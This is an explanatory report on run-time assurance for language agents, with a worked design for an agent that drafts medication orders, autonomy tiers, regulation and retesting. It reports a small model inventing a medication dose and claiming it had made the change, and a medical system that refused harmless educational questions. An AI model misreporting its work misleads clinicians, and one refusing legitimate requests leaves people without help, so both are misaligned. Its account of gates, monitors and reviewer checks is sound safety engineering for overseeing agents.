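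Run-time assurance is the broader name for designs that check and correct a controller while it operates. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 fighter jet. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

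The monitor has to act while the safe controller can still prevent harm. For a car moving toward a wall at speed $v$, with distance $d$ left and maximum braking $a$, this means keeping

$$v^2 \leq 2ad$$

At 20 meters per second, with braking of 8 meters per second squared, the monitor must apply the brakes at least 25 meters from the wall.

The F-16 system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Users could similarly lose trust in a gate that often blocks actions it should allow.

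Sha adds three conditions. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run in time, and it must keep working despite the faults the designers planned for. For a medication agent, this means the agent can't edit the dose limits or the code that checks them, and no order takes effect while the check is unavailable.

### Where language agents differ

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) warns that this pattern is hard to apply to language agents, because their failures come from errors in probabilistic reasoning rather than faulty hardware. That difference alone may not matter much, because run-time assurance already protects against human failures such as a pilot losing consciousness. Sha's examples also include a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine but must prevent a lethal dose. Three other differences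 are more serious obstacles.

The rules for an agent are usually incomplete. No formula determines whether a treatment is right for a patient, whereas terrain, speed and altitude largely determine whether an aircraft will hit the ground. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate reliably enforces the approval procedure, but the judgment about whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

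The data may also be wrong. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, but a hospital database can return an incomplete allergy list without any error. Wan and colleagues prove that no gate can fully overcome this. For two situations that require different decisions,

$$\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \geq 1$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the risk of permitting a dangerous action, $\beta$ is the probability of withholding a safe one, and $\delta$ measures how well the data distinguish the two situations. A patient with an unrecorded penicillin allergy looks the same to the gate as a patient with no allergy, so $\delta$ is zero. If the gate permits penicillin for 99% of patients with no allergy and otherwise identical records, it also permits it for 99% of those with an unrecorded one.

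Finally, an agent often has no obvious safe state. A car can stop and an aircraft can climb, but an agent that stops may leave a patient without an antibiotic. Stopping is worse if the agent has already cancelled the old prescription. Hobbs and colleagues require each action to leave a safe action available. In this case, the old prescription should stay active until a clinician signs the new one.

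### Stating what the agent may do

A safety argument needs a precise claim. The most detailed proposal for one comes from finance. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that every agent in use should have a profile with this scope:

$$S(D) = (T, O, A^+, A^-, C)$$

Here $D$ is the deployed agent, $T$ its level of autonomy, $O$ the setting in which it works, $A^+$ and $A^-$ the kinds of action it may and may not take, and $C$ its controls. The claim covers the whole deployment, including the model version, harness, tools and access rights, so a vendor's test of the model is not enough to support it.

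The level of autonomy depends partly on who or what takes over when the agent can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads and suggests, while a person does the work | None needed |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | That person |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, with a person approving every important action | The person who approves |
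| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at set triggers | A person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Works without approvals, inside limits enforced by code | A tested safe state |

An agent with an approval button belongs in T3 rather than T2 if people approve by reflex. To check for this, Hsu and colleagues look at how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice planted errors. They add that a well-designed T4 agent with a tested safe state can be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable.

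The evidence for a profile has three levels. At the first, the institution describes the agent from its own documents and settings. At the second, the institution tests the agent, and at the third, an independent assessor tests it. A profile's overall level is the lowest level of any of its parts. An agent that fails a required safety test can't have a tested profile, however high its average success rate. The proposal is a working draft without trial results, so nobody yet knows whether profiles predict real incidents.

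### From hazards to controls

The following procedure combines these ideas:

1. List the hazards, including harm from actions the agent fails to take.
2. Assign each hazard a control, such as removing a tool, adding a gate or requiring a person's review. If no control is good enough, narrow the agent's task.
3. Write down what each control assumes, and have code check those assumptions where it can.
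4. Define what happens after a rejection, a crash or a request for help, and test it. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a planned test of agents that manage computer networks, measures how long the system takes to reach a safe state.
5. Put a person's approval before any serious action whose correctness code can't decide.
6. Log each proposal, the data behind it, the version of the rules, the decision and any change a reviewer made.
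7. List the changes that require new tests.

### An agent that drafts medication orders

Suppose dictation software transcribes a clinician's spoken request, and an agent drafts a structured order from the text. Only the clinician can sign the order, and no pharmacy or nurse can act on it until it is signed. This is a T2 agent. It may read charts and draft orders, but it has no tool to sign or cancel orders or to give medication.

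| Hazard | Control | What the control assumes | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Code takes the patient's identity from the open chart | The clinician opened the right chart | No draft without an open chart |
| Known allergy | Code compares the drug's ingredients with the allergy list | The list is complete and uses matching codes | A pharmacist decides |
| Dose above the limit | Code adds the new dose to active orders and applies the limit | Weight, kidney function and units are correct | The clinician gets the draft back with the reason |
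| Invented dose | Code checks that the dose appears in the request | The clinician stated the intended dose | The agent asks the clinician |
| Opioid without naloxone, which reverses an overdose | Code looks for an active naloxone order | Drug codes and order status are correct | The clinician adds it or records a reason |
| Permitted dose of the wrong drug | The clinician compares the drug with the diagnosis | The clinician reads the draft carefully | A pharmacist contacts the clinician |
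| Forgotten order | Code lists requests that have no signed order after a set time | The system recorded the request | A nurse gets an alert |

In an example from *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), the small model Qwen 2.5 7B was asked to update a patient's medication but wasn't given the new dose. It invented one, reporting that it had changed the patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,500 mg twice a day. After additional safety training, the same model asked for the missing dose instead.

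If the hospital limited metformin to 2,550 mg a day, the dose gate would reject this order, which totals 3,000 mg a day. It would accept an invented dose of 1,000 mg twice a day, but the check against the clinician's request would reject both.

Even a simple rule can contain errors. *GRASP* (2026) lists common mistakes in the naloxone check, such as counting completed opioid orders as active, or searching free text for a drug's name instead of matching its exact code. A pharmacist should review the list of codes, and developers should test the rule on completed orders, empty charts and charts that contain only other drugs.

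A correct rule can still give a wrong result if its data is wrong. Suppose the limit for a drug is 15 mg per kilogram and a child weighs 20 kg (44 pounds), so the correct limit is 300 mg. If someone recorded the weight as 44 kg, the gate would set the limit at 660 mg and accept a 600 mg dose, twice the correct limit. Code can compare the weight with the child's age and earlier measurements and send implausible values to a pharmacist, but these checks can't detect every error.

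The limits can't catch a permitted dose of the wrong drug. Suppose the clinician asks for 25 mg of hydroxyzine for itching, but the dictation software writes "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure. A dose of 25 mg is normal for both. The patient isn't allergic to either, and the draft matches the written request, so every gate accepts the order. Code could require a diagnosis and compare it with the drug's approved uses, but doctors prescribe many drugs for other purposes, so this check would also block legitimate orders.

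The limits also miss an unrecorded allergy, a wrong diagnosis and a harmful interaction that nobody included in the rules. The hospital depends on human review to catch these errors. The approval screen should therefore show the drug, its purpose, the dose and what would change, and the signature should apply only to that exact order.

The hospital can test its reviewers by planting wrong drafts and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, the true share they miss could still be as high as 9.5%. If one draft in 200 names the wrong drug and reviewers miss a tenth of those, one order in 2,000 will be wrong after review, or one every two days in a hospital with 1,000 orders a day. The hospital may decide this is too many and restrict the agent to drugs whose names are hard to confuse.

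### Experience in medicine, finance and industry

Medical agents already use parts of this design. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026) describes CareConnect, an agent that schedules clinic appointments. A rule-based filter screens each message before it reaches the model, and answers emergencies and requests for medical advice with fixed responses or passes them to staff. The harness also checks every tool call and limits how many steps the agent can take. The response is predictable once the filter recognizes an emergency, but a patient may describe one in words that the rules don't cover.

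*Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a trial design for agents that advise pharmacy customers. The design divides the task among several agents to make their behavior more predictable while keeping the conversation flexible. The paper is a proof of concept and concludes that more reliable ways to organize the agents are needed.

Applying a safety check too broadly can also hurt performance. *MDIA* (2026), a system of several agents that answers medical questions, compares drugs with the patient's condition before writing a document. For example, it should add a warning to a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhea to a patient with a fever. When the developers extended the check from writing tasks to all tasks, the overall score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a sample of 50. The system had begun to refuse harmless educational questions that mentioned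 drugs. A language model appears to perform this check, so the result doesn't measure how reliable coded limits are.

*MDIA* also cites a 2025 evaluation of medication safety in Britain's National Health Service. The language model system detected every case with a clinical problem but fully resolved only 46.9% of cases. Its most common failure was applying guidelines without considering the patient's circumstances. Fixed dose limits can fail in the same way, which is one reason to let a clinician override some of them with a recorded explanation.

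*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) surveys agents that draft orders or referrals and wait for a clinician's signature. It finds that systems with many tools often lack a complete record linking one step to the next, which makes failures hard to reconstruct.

Financial companies use agents widely, but this does not show that the agents are safe. According to figures that Hsu and colleagues collected, 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents, and the payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 code changes from agents each week after human review.

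*ADMITBench* (2026) tests advisory systems for industrial control and keeps the safety decision separate from the model. The model proposes an action, and an independent program reports the first check that the proposal fails. The test offers no formal guarantee for a working plant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a stronger arrangement based on Simplex, in which a learned controller stays in control only while the assumptions behind its safety argument hold.

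Alibaba's own incident counts, described earlier, give better operational evidence for its check on memory copies, but that check covers only one well-understood hazard.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Few official requirements say how reliable an individual agent must be. Hsu and colleagues summarize the main frameworks as follows:

| Framework | What it asks for or offers | What it leaves open |
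|---|---|---|
| US banking guidance SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Leaves generative AI and agents to banks' broader risk management | Any specific test for agents |
| Singapore's SAFR (July 2026) | Checks of identity, authority, controls and risk limits before each action, with a tamper-evident log | Evidence that outsiders can use to judge the whole deployment |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, logging, human oversight and robustness for high-risk systems | A scale of autonomy and a measure of an agent's reliability |
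| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A process for identifying, measuring and managing risks | Numerical thresholds |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An auditable system for managing AI across an organization | The behavior of any particular agent |

SAFR is the closest of these to the gates in this procedure. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published it with industry partners as a reference model. Hsu and colleagues designed their profile to fill the gaps in the last column, so other readers of the same frameworks might describe those gaps differently. NIST, the US standards institute, has also given priority in new agent standards to security tests, agent identity and compatibility between systems.

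Rules in older safety-critical fields are more specific. According to Rabanser and colleagues, US rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically, and they set response times for computers in nuclear reactors. Hobbs and colleagues list a 2021 standard from ASTM International for using run-time assurance to limit the behavior of complex aircraft systems. An agent that controlled such equipment would have to meet these requirements as well as any new rules for AI.

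### Retesting after a change

A new model resets the count of clean runs, because the old runs came from a different system. If a supplier replaced its model every 60 days, a hospital would need 5,000 clean runs a day to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100,000 before the next replacement. The evidence for the dose gate remains valid as long as its code, data and position in the harness stay the same.

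| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model version | All agent runs, false blocks and planted errors for reviewers |
| Prompt or tool description | All agent runs |
| New tool or wider access | The hazard list, attempts to bypass the gate, and all agent runs |
| Dose limits, drug codes or gate code | Boundary tests, proofs and replays of earlier orders |
| Approval screen or staffing | Planted errors for reviewers |

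Changing the model can make reviewers more likely to miss a mistake, even when the review interface stays the same. If the new model makes fewer mistakes, reviewers may stop reading carefully, and the remaining mistakes may look more plausible.

Hsu and colleagues describe a bank's agent that handles payment problems but is not allowed to move money. When the supplier releases a new model version, the bank suspends the agent's profile until the agent passes new tests. Their sample profiles expire after a month even if nothing has changed.

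The result of a retest can be uncertain. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives one of three verdicts by comparing a 95% confidence interval with the required success rate. In its example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 runs the interval's lower end is 78.9%. The verdict is "inconclusive", so the team must run more tests before approving the agent. A hospital should keep using the old version, or return to drafting orders by hand, until the new version passes.

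Monitoring can reveal changes that nobody announces. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP01 Design agents for specific and atomic tasks* recommends tracking how often an agent completes its task and follows the required output format, with alarms when these rates drift. For the medication agent, the hospital could also track rejections by each gate and corrections by clinicians. A sudden rise in either could indicate a changed model or a broken data feed. A fall in corrections could mean better drafts or less careful review, and planting errors in some drafts to see whether clinicians catch them can help the hospital tell which.
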